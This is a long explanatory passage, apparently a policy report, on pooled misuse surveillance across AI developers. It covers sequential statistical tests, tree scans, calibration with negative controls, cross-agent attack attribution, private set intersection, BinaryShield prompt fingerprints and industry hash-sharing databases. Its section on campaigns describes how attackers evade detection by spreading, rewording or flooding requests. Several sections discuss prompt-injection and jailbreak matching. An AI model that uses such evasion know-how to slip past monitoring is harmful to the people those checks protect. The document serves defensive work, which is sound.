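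The usual method in vaccine safety is the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink used it to monitor a new meningococcal vaccine. Eight health plans updated their records every week and needed to share only counts.

At each look, the analyst adds up all the events so far, O, and the number expected if the vaccine were harmless, E. If O is no larger than E, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score measures how much better a raised risk fits the data than no added risk does:

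score = O × ln(O ÷ E) − (O − E)

The analyst finds the threshold by simulation, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) explains. A computer generates perhaps a million imaginary histories in which the vaccine does no harm, calculates the score at every planned look, and keeps the highest score from each history. The threshold is the lowest value that no more than 5% of the histories exceed. Monitoring stops with a signal if the real score passes the threshold. Otherwise, monitoring stops without a signal at a limit set in advance.

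A score can fall as well as rise. In the meningococcal study, one case of low platelet count had occurred by week 12, when 0.083 were expected. The score was 1.58, below the threshold of 2.86. A second case that week would have raised the score to 4.45 and triggered a signal. No more cases appeared that year, so the expected count rose while the observed count stayed at one, and the score fell to 0.63. After 106 weeks and about 120,000 doses, none of the outcomes had produced a signal.

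Lieu and colleagues also ran the test on old records of the first American rotavirus vaccine. It would have produced a signal in May 1999, about when people first noticed the problem in voluntary reports. Weekly counting is therefore not always faster than waiting for reports of harm.

Another disadvantage of MaxSPRT for misuse is that it adds each new week to all the earlier ones. This suits a vaccine whose risk is present from the first dose, but a campaign can start at any time. By the fourth week of the bank query, the developers had counted 352 accounts against 320 expected, which scores only 1.5, whereas the fourth week alone would score 5.7. If the same rise came after 40 quiet weeks, the score would take six weeks to pass a threshold of 4. The centre could score only the latest few weeks, or search over possible starting dates, as long as it set the threshold by simulating the same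 search.

The centre would also have to decide how to handle a developer's corrections to old counts. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume the data from earlier tests will not change. AI developers would break that assumption whenever they reversed a ban or relabelled old sessions, so the centre might need to freeze each week's figures.

### Searching a tree of behaviours

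MaxSPRT tests one outcome chosen beforehand. The tree-based scan statistic (TreeScan), which Sentinel uses to search for unexpected harms, tests many related outcomes together.

The analyst first arranges the outcomes in a hierarchy. In an example from *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving, is a single leaf, and diseases of the digestive system are one of the largest branches. An AI version might have a branch for fake login pages, with separate leaves for banks, email providers, delivery companies and tax offices.

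The software then cuts the tree at every leaf and branch. For each cut, it adds up the observed and expected cases beyond that point and calculates a score. A simple version uses the same formula as MaxSPRT. If each of the four leaves had 29 accounts when 20 were expected, each leaf would score about 1.8, but the branch would score 7.1. A fraud ring that varied its targets could show up on the branch even when no single leaf looked unusual.

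Next, the software takes the highest score anywhere in the tree and checks whether chance could have produced it. It generates thousands of random datasets with no real excess, searches each one the same way and records its highest score. If the real score is higher than 95% of these scores, it counts as a signal. The random datasets have as many overlapping branches as the real one, so the comparison accounts for the number of places searched.

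A version in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* compares each branch with the rest of the tree:

score = c × ln(c ÷ x) + (C − c) × ln((C − c) ÷ (X − x))

Here c is the number of reports on the branch for one drug, x is the number on that branch for all drugs, and C and X are the corresponding totals for the whole tree. The test considers only branches with more than their share of the drug's reports. An AI network could replace the drug with the current week and "all drugs" with a longer reference period. Then a general influx of customers would not make every branch look suspicious.

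*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 studies that developed or used the method. Of the 16 vaccine studies, 11 used a version that searches periods of time as well as branches, which would help with campaigns whose start date is unknown. The review also describes simulations in which small samples led to too many false alarms because some outcomes had no earlier cases to compare with. New or very rare kinds of misuse would have the same problem.

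TreeScan can find an unexpected excess, but only among categories already in the tree, and only if they are arranged sensibly. A ring that divided its work among several systems might add a few cases to three distant branches and not stand out on any of them.

### When databases disagree

Both methods adjust for chance, but neither corrects a biased comparison. Medical databases differ in which patients they cover and how doctors record illnesses. For example, the diagnosis on an insurance bill may be a disease that the doctor ordered a test to rule out.

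*A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies* (Madigan, Stang and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments by the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP). In one experiment, researchers ran the same analyses of 53 pairs of a drug and a possible harm in ten databases. They used cohort studies, which compare groups of people, and self-controlled case series, which compare periods on and off the drug in the same people.

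Eleven of the 53 pairs with the cohort design, and 19 with the self-controlled design, had a statistically significant decrease in risk in one database and a significant increase in another. The databases agreed on both direction and significance for only nine pairs with the cohort design and five with the self-controlled design.

These disagreements occurred even though the researchers held the method constant, so a common data model and a shared program would not be enough to make AI developers' results agree. In *Exploration of Heterogeneity in Distributed Research Network Drug Safety Analyses*, Hansen, Zeng and colleagues (2014) recommend formally checking how much the sites differ, and warn that pooling may be inappropriate when they differ a lot.

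The bank query would pass such a check. Its fourth-week increases ranged from 30% at developer A to 71% at D, but D's count was so small that chance could easily explain the difference. If all 36 extra accounts in the simpler example were at one developer, that example would fail the check. The centre could then ask that company whether it had found a campaign or just changed its classifier.

### Checking against behaviour that should not change

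Developers can agree on a wrong result if they all share the same bias. Researchers can measure some of that bias with negative controls, which are comparisons where they have good reason to expect no effect. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of ingrown nails in a comparison of dabigatran and warfarin. Neither drug should cause ingrown nails, so a difference in how often the two groups get them would suggest that the comparison is biased.

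Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, applied three published study designs to drugs with no known link to the harm in question. The cohort study looked at liver injury, and the other two looked at bleeding in the stomach or upper bowel. At the usual 5% standard, about two drugs in each row should have produced a false finding:

| Design | Unrelated drugs tested | False findings | False findings after calibration |
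|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | 34 | 17 | 2 |
| Case-control | 46 | 33 | 5 |
| Self-controlled case series | 46 | 33 | 3 |

Calibration uses the controls to estimate how wrong the design tends to be. The researchers fitted a bell curve to the controls' errors, with average μ and spread σ, and judged each new result by

z = (y − μ) ÷ √(σ² + s²)

where y is the logarithm of the estimated effect and s is its ordinary statistical uncertainty. The antidepressant sertraline had appeared to double the odds of bleeding, with less than a one in 1,000 probability of a result that extreme by chance. After calibration that probability was 71% in the case-control study, because many unrelated drugs had produced equally large effects. The link between the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and liver injury survived calibration.

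A larger network reduces s but not σ. In the pooling example, suppose ordinary requests for fake login pages rise and fall together at all four developers, perhaps because of news stories or the academic year, with a standard deviation of 10%. The campaign's pooled excess would then fall from 4.0 standard deviations to 3.0. If the shared swings were 20%, it would fall to 2.0, and a threshold low enough to flag it would again produce false alarms for hundreds of the 10,000 patterns.

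A 2023 study by Schuemie's group tested calibration together with MaxSPRT on records of swine flu vaccination from 2009 and 2010, using 93 negative controls, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. When the researchers checked the records monthly, nine times in all, and compared them with the previous year's rates, 28.0% of the controls produced a false alarm with neither correction. MaxSPRT alone reduced this to 18.3%, calibration alone to 10.8%, and the two together to 5.4%. When the researchers instead compared vaccinated people with themselves at other times, only 4.3% of the controls produced a false alarm, even with neither correction.

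The bank query resembles the less reliable of these comparisons because it measures the current week against earlier ones. Comparing each account with itself would be difficult when criminals keep opening new accounts. Calibration would therefore probably be worth the effort, although it also makes real effects easier to miss.

For an AI network, suitable controls might be requests for restaurant websites, wedding invitations or a login page for the user's own shop. They should be exposed to the same changes in customers, software and classifier error as the behaviour of interest. Accounts whose ID number ends in seven would be a poor control, because nothing would bias that count. The network might track 60 controls and expect about three false alarms a week at the 5% level. If 15 controls triggered alarms in the same week, the centre should distrust that week's other signals. Each developer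 would need its own calibration, since Schuemie and his co-authors warn that one database's errors cannot be used to estimate another's.

AI developers could also test the network by having their staff secretly carry out a harmless imitation of a campaign, with a known number of accounts at each company. The query would have to stop excluding those test accounts during the exercise. Such a test would be unethical in medicine, and drug researchers have far fewer cases where they know the right answer, because well-established vaccine side effects are rare and doctors already take precautions against them. Planted campaigns would show how much the network misses, although real criminals might behave differently from the staff imitating them.

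### How campaigns differ from side effects

Unlike a drug's side effects, the people running a campaign can respond to being monitored. If they need 36 accounts, they could use nine a week for four weeks instead of all of them at once. The pooled excess would then be 1.0 standard deviation each week, or 2.0 over the whole month. They could also reword their requests, or make large numbers of harmless ones to keep investigators busy. If the centre regularly updates its estimate of a normal week, a campaign that grows slowly enough could become part of that estimate.

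Keeping the thresholds and definitions secret would make evasion harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the network's work. Sentinel has much less need for secrecy and publishes its analysis tools. Evasion also limits attackers, because a fraud ring that has to work at a quarter of the speed will probably reach fewer victims.

New AI models would cause false alarms. If a popular release increased all requests for web pages by 20%, the expected number of matching accounts would rise from 80 to 96. A centre that still expected 80 would see an excess of 1.8 standard deviations. Dividing by the number of accounts that asked for any web page would correct for overall growth, but not for a model that attracted a different kind of customer.

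Vaccine researchers had a similar problem when they first tested their methods. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, which contradicted earlier studies. The researchers found that recorded seizures had been rising, probably because the health plans were collecting more data. Lieu and colleagues partly avoided this bias by comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated children from around the same time. An AI network could compare a developer that has just released a model with those that haven't, though users who switched between them would affect both counts.

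Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) concluded from the Vaccine Safety Datalink's experience that better data and definitions can prevent some false signals, but that others are unavoidable in any active surveillance system. They considered medical record review indispensable for investigating a signal.

People who use several AI systems create a less obvious problem. Most of Sentinel's patients appear in only one database at a time, according to the Sentinel Operations Center, but many people use two or three chatbots in the same week. In the extreme case, where every matching user has an account at all four developers, the 80 expected accounts belong to 20 people. The standard deviation of the total is then 17.9 instead of 8.9, and the campaign's excess is 2.0 standard deviations, the same as each developer sees alone, so pooling gains nothing. Real overlap is surely smaller, but without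 an estimate of it the centre would be overconfident in its signals.

### Linking sessions by how the attacker works

Investigators can look for sessions that seem to be the work of the same attacker, instead of counting a behaviour. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents that different teams within one organisation might run. In the test, an attacker sends each agent a variation of the same malicious instruction, so each agent's own safeguards have access to only one incident. All the traffic passes through a shared proxy, a gateway that records prompts, tool calls and their timing.

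The researchers' software gives every pair of sessions a similarity score based on their tool sequences and prompt styles. It also measures timing, but timing helped so little that the researchers gave it no weight. They tested the software on artificial data in which 70% of sessions were harmless, 15% were isolated attacks and 15% belonged to campaigns. A pair from the same campaign scored higher than a pair from different campaigns 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods based on how dangerous each session looked on its own achieved about 52% at best.

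The result barely changed when simulated attackers altered their wording, timing and tool sequences all at once, but it depended heavily on writing style. In a harder test, each attacker used two styles and shared each one with other attackers. The combined score then fell to 60%, below the 69% for tool sequences alone. Style alone scored 27%, well below chance, because it matched different attackers who wrote alike.

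Park and colleagues do not claim that the method works against attackers who can see its scores and adjust to them. They caution that real logs may have missing tool calls or inconsistent timestamps, and that ordinary teams develop habits that make their sessions look alike. They recommend using the scores to decide what an analyst reads first, rather than to block anyone automatically.

The number of possible pairs is another obstacle. A thousand sessions form 499,500 pairs, and a ten-session campaign accounts for 45 of them. If 1% of the unrelated pairs scored as high as the campaign's pairs, there would be about 5,000 false matches. The software would be more practical once a count had narrowed the search to a few dozen accounts at each developer.

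Separate AI companies have no shared proxy, although an API aggregator comes close to being one. Park and colleagues note that comparing sessions across organisations would require a privacy technique such as private set intersection or secure aggregation. The fingerprints are also sensitive, because they can capture a person's writing habits.

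## Matching accounts, files and prompts between companies

Suppose developer A's investigators read the conversations from the 52 A accounts used to request fake bank login pages, and decide that three belong to one fraud ring. They have three email addresses, a payment card and some distinctive prompts, and want to know whether B, C or D has seen any of them. They can't find this out by counting. A could send the details to the other developers, if the law allowed it, but those developers would then learn about people who had never used their products, some of whom A may have accused by mistake.

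### Why hashes of email addresses give little protection

Companies often try to solve this problem with hashes. A hash function turns an email address into a fixed-length string of characters. The same address always produces the same string, and the calculation can't practically be reversed. Company A could send Company B the hashes of its banned addresses, and Company B could compare them with the hashes of its own customers' addresses.

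B can recover an email address without running the calculation backwards, by hashing every address it can find until one of the results matches a string from A. MarTech's *FTC PrivacyCon* reports an estimate of somewhat more than four billion email addresses worldwide, and a modern graphics card can compute billions of simple hashes per second. Hackers have also published huge lists of addresses stolen from companies. In *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies*, Reardon, Egelman and colleagues used such lists to recover 88% of the hashed addresses they had obtained from data brokers. With password-cracking techniques, they recovered 97% of about 6 million. *Four cents to deanonymize*, by Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, describes a marketing company that charged $0.04 per address to do this for customers.

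Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, note that guessing also works on hashed phone numbers, internet addresses and Social Security numbers. The developers could mix a secret key into every hash to stop outsiders from guessing. But each developer would need the key to hash its own list, so B could still guess the addresses on A's list.

Guessing is much harder for a photograph or a long prompt, because B would already need to have the same file or text. Plain hashes therefore work better for matching files than for matching people.

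### How private set intersection works

Private set intersection prevents this kind of guessing because each company uses a key that it never shares. The version in OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* builds on a 1970s method that lets two people agree on a secret while someone listens.

A and B first agree on a large prime number, p, and a hash function, H, that turns each address into a number below p. A chooses a secret key, a, and B chooses a secret key, b. To mask a number, a company raises it to the power of its key and keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. The order of the two masks does not matter:

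(H(x)<sup>a</sup>)<sup>b</sup> = (H(x)<sup>b</sup>)<sup>a</sup> = H(x)<sup>ab</sup> (all as remainders after dividing by p)

If an address is on both lists, it ends up as the same number whichever company masked it first. Here is an example with three addresses on each list, where p is 101, A's key is 3 and B's key is 7:

| List | Address | Number from the hash | After the owner's key | After both keys |
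|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kim | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| A | Lee | 35 | 51 | **15** |
| A | Max | 58 | 81 | 68 |
| B | Lee | 35 | 34 | **15** |
| B | Noa | 20 | 33 | 82 |
| B | Sam | 77 | 85 | 45 |

A sends 11, 51 and 81 to B, which masks them again and returns 29, 15 and 68 in the same order. B also sends 34, 33 and 85, and A masks those to get 15, 82 and 45. The number 15 appears in both results. It is second in B's reply, and Lee is second on A's list, so A learns that Lee is on B's list too. A also learns that B has two other addresses, but not whose they are.

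B might guess that Kim is on A's list and calculate the number 12, but it cannot turn 12 into 11 without A's key. With numbers this small, B could find the key by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the key on an ordinary computer.

Google has used a related method to calculate how often an advertising campaign led to purchases when one company knows who saw the advert and another knows who bought the product. *On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes the system, which reveals the number of people on both lists and the sum of a value attached to them, such as their spending, but not who they are. *Private Intersection-Sum Protocols with Applications to Attributing Aggregate Ad Conversions* explains that the deployed version used double masking like that in the example, and that sending the data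 cost more than computing. AI developers could get a similar count if B shuffled A's numbers before returning them. A would then know that one of its three banned customers was on B's list, but not which one.

### What a dishonest participant can still learn

The method hides the items that do not match, but it cannot verify that a company has submitted its real list. A could add the addresses of journalists or politicians and find out which of them were on B's list. If A submitted all four billion addresses, it would recover B's entire list. B could also leave out items it wanted to keep to itself, and A would have no way to notice.

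Limiting the size of each list would prevent A from testing addresses in bulk. At 1,000 addresses a week, testing four billion would take about 77,000 years. But A needs only one guess to check on a particular person, so an auditor would also have to confirm that each address belonged to an account A had banned.

The developers would also have to decide which accounts B puts on its list. If B lists only accounts it has banned, A finds nothing when B has missed the fraud ring, which is when a warning would help most. If B lists all its customers, A learns which of its banned users are also B's customers. It would be better to let B see the matches instead. A would mask B's numbers and return them in order, and B would do the final comparison. B could then examine its own customer's account, while A would learn only how many entries B had submitted.

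Private set intersection also needs an exact match, so a capital letter or an extra dot in an email address can make it miss a match unless both companies first format their addresses the same way. Payment cards may be more useful than email addresses because they are harder to replace. Shared payment methods helped Anthropic identify DeepSeek's accounts.

### Matching prompts that are similar

People rarely send exactly the same prompt twice, and a change of one word produces a different hash. BinaryShield, a system from Microsoft, tries to match prompts that have similar meanings. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, designed it for prompt injection, a term they use broadly enough to include jailbreaks. Once one service has flagged a suspicious prompt, BinaryShield turns it into a fingerprint in four steps:

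1. Software replaces personal details, such as names and account numbers, with general labels such as "[PERSON]".
2. A language model converts the remaining text into an embedding, which in one version is a list of 768 numbers.
3. The system replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0.
4. It randomly flips some of these bits. The probability of keeping a bit is e<sup>α</sup> ÷ (e<sup>α</sup> + 1), where a smaller α means more noise.

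The service sends the fingerprint to other services, which look for similar ones in their own logs and report only how many they found. They measure similarity by counting the bits that differ. With α set to 2, each bit has about a 12% chance of flipping, so the noise changes about 92 of the 768 bits. Two noisy fingerprints of the same prompt would differ in about 161 bits on average, compared with 384 for two random fingerprints, so prompts that differ slightly could still match.

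Gill and colleagues compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older method that responds mainly to wording, on real attack prompts that GPT-4o had reworded. When GPT-4o replaced ten or fewer words, both methods found nearly every match. When it paraphrased the whole prompt, BinaryShield achieved an F1 score of 0.94 and SimHash 0.77. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of real matches found, and a perfect score is 1.

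BinaryShield's high F1 score depends partly on the test, in which half the pairs were real matches. BinaryShield found 95% of those matches, and 92% of the matches it reported were correct, so it also matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing one fingerprint with 10 million unrelated prompts would produce about 800,000 false matches. A stricter cut-off would reduce that number but miss more paraphrases.

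In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed the attack prompts with real chatbot conversations in a collection of 100,000 entries. The correct match ranked first in 79.2% of searches and in the top five in 92.9%, so an analyst who reads the five closest results would usually find the related attack, if there is one. Ordinary embeddings, with no added privacy, ranked the correct match first in 85.3% of searches, but took 14.5 seconds to do all the searches, compared with 0.38 seconds for the private method. Every search had a correct match, so the test didn't measure how often an analyst would waste time on a log that contained none.

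The tests also didn't cover what a determined human attacker might do. All the paraphrases came from one language model, and all the prompts were in English. Park and colleagues also point out that BinaryShield only shares prompts that a service has already flagged. The harmless-looking requests in a divided campaign would therefore never get a fingerprint.

### Does the fingerprint hide the prompt?

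Gill and colleagues describe the random flipping as a formal privacy guarantee and call the protection at α = 2 "meaningful". The mathematics supports this for a single bit but not for a whole fingerprint.

In differential privacy, α is the epsilon for one bit. With α = 2, seeing that bit can change the odds between two possible prompts by a factor of at most e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. Epsilons add up when one piece of text affects several results, and a prompt affects all 768 bits, so the worst-case total is 768 × 2 = 1,536. A total of 1 would limit the change in odds to a factor of about 2.7, but at 1,536 the limit is a number more than 600 digits long, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Two unrelated prompts would usually differ in only about half of their bits, but the total would still be around 768.

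Adding enough noise to make the guarantee strong would make the system useless. At α = 0.1, the correct match never ranked first in a collection of 50,000 entries, yet the total over 768 bits would still be about 77, too high for a strong guarantee.

In practice, someone who suspects what a prompt contains can also simply fingerprint their guesses and see which is closest to the prompt's fingerprint. BinaryShield finds matches the same way, so any setting that allows matching also allows this kind of guessing. If a service fingerprinted the same prompt many times with fresh noise, an observer could also compare the copies and cancel out most of the noise.

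This does not show that a stranger could read the prompt. The fingerprint keeps only the sign of each number, which removes a lot of information, and an observer would need a good guess at the prompt or software trained to reconstruct text. Researchers have built such software for ordinary embeddings, but Gill and colleagues did not test it against their fingerprints.

BinaryShield is designed for separate services within one company, where employees work under the same security policies. Competing AI developers would have more reason to study each other's fingerprints. A sensible precaution would be to have a person confirm that each prompt is a real attack before sending its fingerprint. Leaking a wrongly flagged conversation about someone's illness would be a much greater loss of privacy than leaking a jailbreak.

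For that narrower purpose, BinaryShield could be useful. The operators of "Stop News", for example, used ChatGPT to write prompts for a video model that OpenAI could not identify. OpenAI could have sent fingerprints of those prompts to companies with video models and asked for close matches. BinaryShield would work much less well against distillation, where the prompts looked ordinary.

### GIFCT's database of terrorist material

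Social media companies have been matching files for years. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it had 39 members at the end of 2025. Anthropic joined that year, and X, which had been a founding member as Twitter, left.

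When a GIFCT member finds a video of an attack, it can add labeled hashes of the video to the database without including any information about the user. If someone uploads the same video to another member's service, that service's software detects the match. Each company then decides what to do under its own rules, and a match does not automatically remove anything. GIFCT lists 23 services as connected to the database or in the process of connecting, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord and Zoom. None of Anthropic's services is on the list.

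GIFCT's *Insight* (2023) explains that the database contains hashes from several algorithms, some cryptographic and some perceptual. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. A perceptual hash describes roughly what an image looks like, so a resized or slightly edited copy has a similar hash. Child protection teams also use perceptual hashes. In 2025, 37 members of the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, used one such tool, PhotoDNA.

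At the end of 2025, GIFCT's database had about 2.4 million hashes but only 408,000 different items, nearly all of them images and videos. Hashes labelled with one killing in Udaipur, India, account for 119,764 of the total. The number of hashes grew by about 123,500 during the year, but GIFCT (2025) had counted 408,000 items at the end of 2024, so much of the growth seems to have come from new versions of old material. This suggests that people keep editing files to avoid detection, and that companies can partly keep up if somebody identifies the new versions.

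AI developers could use the database to check files that people upload to their models. It would be little help with what the models produce, because a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match.

The main criticism concerns accuracy. Members can give feedback on each other's hashes, but only about 2% of the hashes have any. Most of that feedback agrees with the label, which is mildly reassuring, but the hashes that members comment on may not be representative. About three-quarters of the behaviour labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, which takes more judgement to identify than a video of a killing. A news report or a historian's archive might contain such footage for a legitimate purpose.

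Outsiders cannot check the entries because only GIFCT and members that sign an agreement have access. Even members may be unable to check an old entry, since a hash cannot be turned back into a picture and the company that added it may have deleted the original. GIFCT lists this as a reason for members to remove hashes. Its account of the database gives the number of hashes and how members labelled them, but not how many matches members found or how many were wrong. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says a working group and terrorism researchers produced recommendations for improving transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT planned to carry out in 2025.

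### Lantern and child safety

The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, which began in 2023, is closer to what AI developers would need because its members share information about people as well as files. The coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* lists 31 participating companies, including Meta, Discord, Roblox, Microsoft and three financial institutions.

Participants shared 983,602 pieces of information, or "signals", in 2025. About 575,000 were web links, 369,000 were hashes and 33,000 were keywords or prompts for generative AI. Only 6,941 (0.7%) contained account information, but account information made up 96% of the signals about grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. Account information is therefore important for finding offenders, while links, hashes and keywords or prompts mostly help companies find material.

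In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was distributing abuse material. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts connected with suspected sales or purchases. The payments looked like ordinary transfers, so they would have been difficult to recognise without Meta's information. Microsoft found several related Xbox accounts. As in OpenAI's exchange with Meta about scams, the companies could see different parts of the same crime.

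Participants reported these results from Lantern signals, in addition to whatever the company that shared the signal had already done:

| Action taken against | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | About 31,500 |
| Web links | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

The 2024 figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The number of accounts fell by about 69% even though the programme grew. The Tech Coalition attributes changes between years partly to how companies track results, but it also acknowledges that companies shared less account information in 2025 and that some signals were too old to be useful. Reporting is voluntary, so the totals are minimums. The number of signals is therefore a poor measure of success.

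Lantern's participants also do much of the work by hand. In 2025, five used an automated connection, while 22 looked up signals through a website. A benefit of the slower method is that a person must review each signal before sharing it, and the company that receives it must investigate before acting. Lantern does not close accounts automatically.

AI developers have played a small part so far. Participants shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated or AI-altered abuse material in 2025, up from 327 the year before, but all were web links from social media companies. Most linked to services that create fake nude images. The Tech Coalition planned to start a group in 2026 for companies with AI products.

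Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, says that publishing more detail about the system could help offenders evade it, expose companies to legal scrutiny and encourage governments to demand users' data. BSR suggests giving some information to a select group and less to the public. This is reasonable for technical details, but it doesn't justify withholding basic error rates. The Tech Coalition's 2025 report doesn't give the number of people wrongly identified or the number of successful appeals. Companies deleted 44,210 signals during the year, but the report doesn't separate mistaken signals from those whose retention period had ended.

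### How health researchers link records

Medical researchers also need to match people between organisations, for instance to find out whether a patient who left a health plan has died. *Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases* (Fuller, Hua and colleagues, 2020) describes how six American health plans would do this using the National Death Index, a government database of death records. Each plan would send its patients' details directly to the index and keep the results behind its own firewall, without showing identities to the other plans or the coordinating centre.

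The index can return several possible matches for one patient, each with a score. It gives extra weight to details that better distinguish people. The researchers intended to use the same program at every health plan to choose the best match, so that one plan would not accept a weak match that another would reject.

They also tried to prevent false matches by limiting whom they searched for. The study would include only men aged 45 or older and women aged 55 or older. Few younger people die, so a larger proportion of the apparent deaths among them would be mistakes. The plans would look up only patients who had a recorded death or had left the plan and not returned. AI developers could likewise search for matches only among accounts that already had some other sign of fraud.

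The method relies on an official list that every health plan trusts, and AI developers have nothing similar. But the biggest difference is the effect of a wrong match. Matching a living patient to someone else's death record makes the estimated death rate very slightly wrong and will probably never affect the patient, whereas an innocent customer whom an AI developer matches to a fraud ring may lose their account.

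### What happens to someone wrongly matched

An exact match shows that two companies have the same detail on record, but not that the same person was using both services. A fraudster may have opened the first account with a stolen card, and the matching account at the second company could belong to the victim. Families share cards, phone companies reissue old numbers, and thousands of people at a university may use the same internet address. Resellers' accounts are a particular problem, because all of a reseller's customers could lose access over a match caused by one of them.

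The mistake can also spread. Suppose A wrongly bans a security trainer for making a fake login page for a course. If B, C and D close the trainer's accounts because of A's signal, four companies will seem to have reached the same conclusion, although only A examined the evidence. One of them might later cite the other three bans as confirmation. To prevent this, each company would have to record whether it decided before or after receiving the signal. In one Lantern case, Roblox and Discord had already removed some of the accounts that Meta's signals pointed to. That is good evidence that Meta was right, because both companies had acted without its help.

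The trainer would find this hard to correct. B might explain only that the account broke its rules, without mentioning A. Even if the trainer found out that A was involved, A might have deleted the conversation after 30 days, so nobody could check what it said. Losing access to several AI systems at once could also be much more serious than losing one, especially for someone whose business depends on them.

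Experience from social media suggests that appeals can uncover many mistakes. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that the Appeals Centre, an independent body, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. This isn't the overall error rate for moderation, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some users won because the platform did not send the disputed content. The disputes also weren't specifically about hash matches.

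AI developers could adopt a similar rule for matches. If A could not produce the evidence behind a signal, it would have to withdraw the signal, and every company that had received it would have to review any action it had taken in response. A would need to keep the relevant conversation while the signal was active and record which companies had received the signal. Private set intersection makes corrections harder when only B sees the matches, because A does not know which companies to notify. A could publish a masked list of withdrawn items for the other developers to check in the same way.

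## Totalling counts without revealing each company's share

The statistical test on the bank query needed only the weekly totals, but each developer had to send its own count to the coordinating centre to be added up. D might object, because its count rose from 7 to 12, and a headline that requests for fake login pages had jumped 71% at D would be accurate but unfair. Cryptography can produce the total without any developer having to disclose its count. But the total can still reveal a company's count, and hiding the counts makes errors in them harder to notice.

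### What a total gives away

If only A and D belonged to the network, their total for the fourth week would be 64. A could subtract its own 52 and learn that D had 12. Encryption can't prevent this, because A needs only the total and its own count.

With four developers, A learns less. By subtracting its own counts from the totals, it can tell that its three competitors together had about 40 matching accounts a week, then 60. From the denominators, A can also tell that it has about as many accounts asking for web pages as the other three put together. If B and C shared their figures with A, the three could calculate D's exactly.

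Repeated queries leak more. If D withdraws and the centre recalculates the fourth week without it, the total falls from 112 to 100, so D must have had 12. Queries can expose customers in the same way. Suppose the centre asks how many business accounts requested a fake login page and gets 52, then repeats the query without hospitals and gets 51. Both numbers are far above the minimum count of five, but together they reveal that exactly one hospital made such a request, perhaps for staff training. Staff who review one result at a time, as Sentinel's partners do, could easily miss this.

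### Random masks that cancel

In a simple version of secure aggregation, each pair of developers privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 999. One developer adds it to its count and the other subtracts it. Everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1,000, so 1,248 becomes 248 and −473 becomes 527. Here are the counts from the fourth week:

| Developer | Real count | Masks | Number sent to the centre |
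|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | + 417 + 124 + 655 | 248 |
| B | 30 | − 417 + 930 + 201 | 744 |
| C | 18 | − 124 − 930 + 563 | 527 |
| D | 12 | − 655 − 201 − 563 | 593 |
| Sum | 112 | 0 | 2,112, which becomes 112 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel out in the sum. The centre learns nothing from D's 593 alone, since different masks could have turned any count into that number. Real systems use much larger numbers and new masks for every query.

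If D's server fails before sending its number, the other three add up to 519 instead of 100. A, B and C could give the centre the masks they shared with D so that it can remove them. But if D's 593 then arrived late, the centre could use the same masks to recover D's count of 12. It would be safer to start again with new masks.

Restarting is easy with four companies but not with millions of phones. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) explains that Google deployed two earlier versions of secure aggregation at scale, but both required phones to stay online for several rounds, which limited their use. Google's new version needs only one message from most phones, while small groups of phones occasionally help unlock the total.

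If an AI network hid the separate counts, the centre could no longer test each developer individually. Totals for smaller groups would help, but in a network of four developers, anyone who knows the overall total and the total for A, B and C can work out D's count. Each developer could still test its own counts privately and tell the centre only whether they were unusual.

### How much noise a weekly count can bear

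Secure aggregation produces an exact total, so it does nothing about subtraction. The noise in differential privacy does limit what anyone can learn that way: adding or removing one account can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is epsilon. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × c ÷ ε

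Here c is the most that the protected person or company can add to the count. The bank query counts each account at most once a week, so c is 1. At an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

That is small beside a campaign. In the earlier example of four equal-sized developers, the network expected 80 accounts and the campaign added 36. The ordinary weekly variation of 8.9 matters much more than the noise:

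| What the noise protects | Standard deviation of the noise | Campaign's excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.0 |
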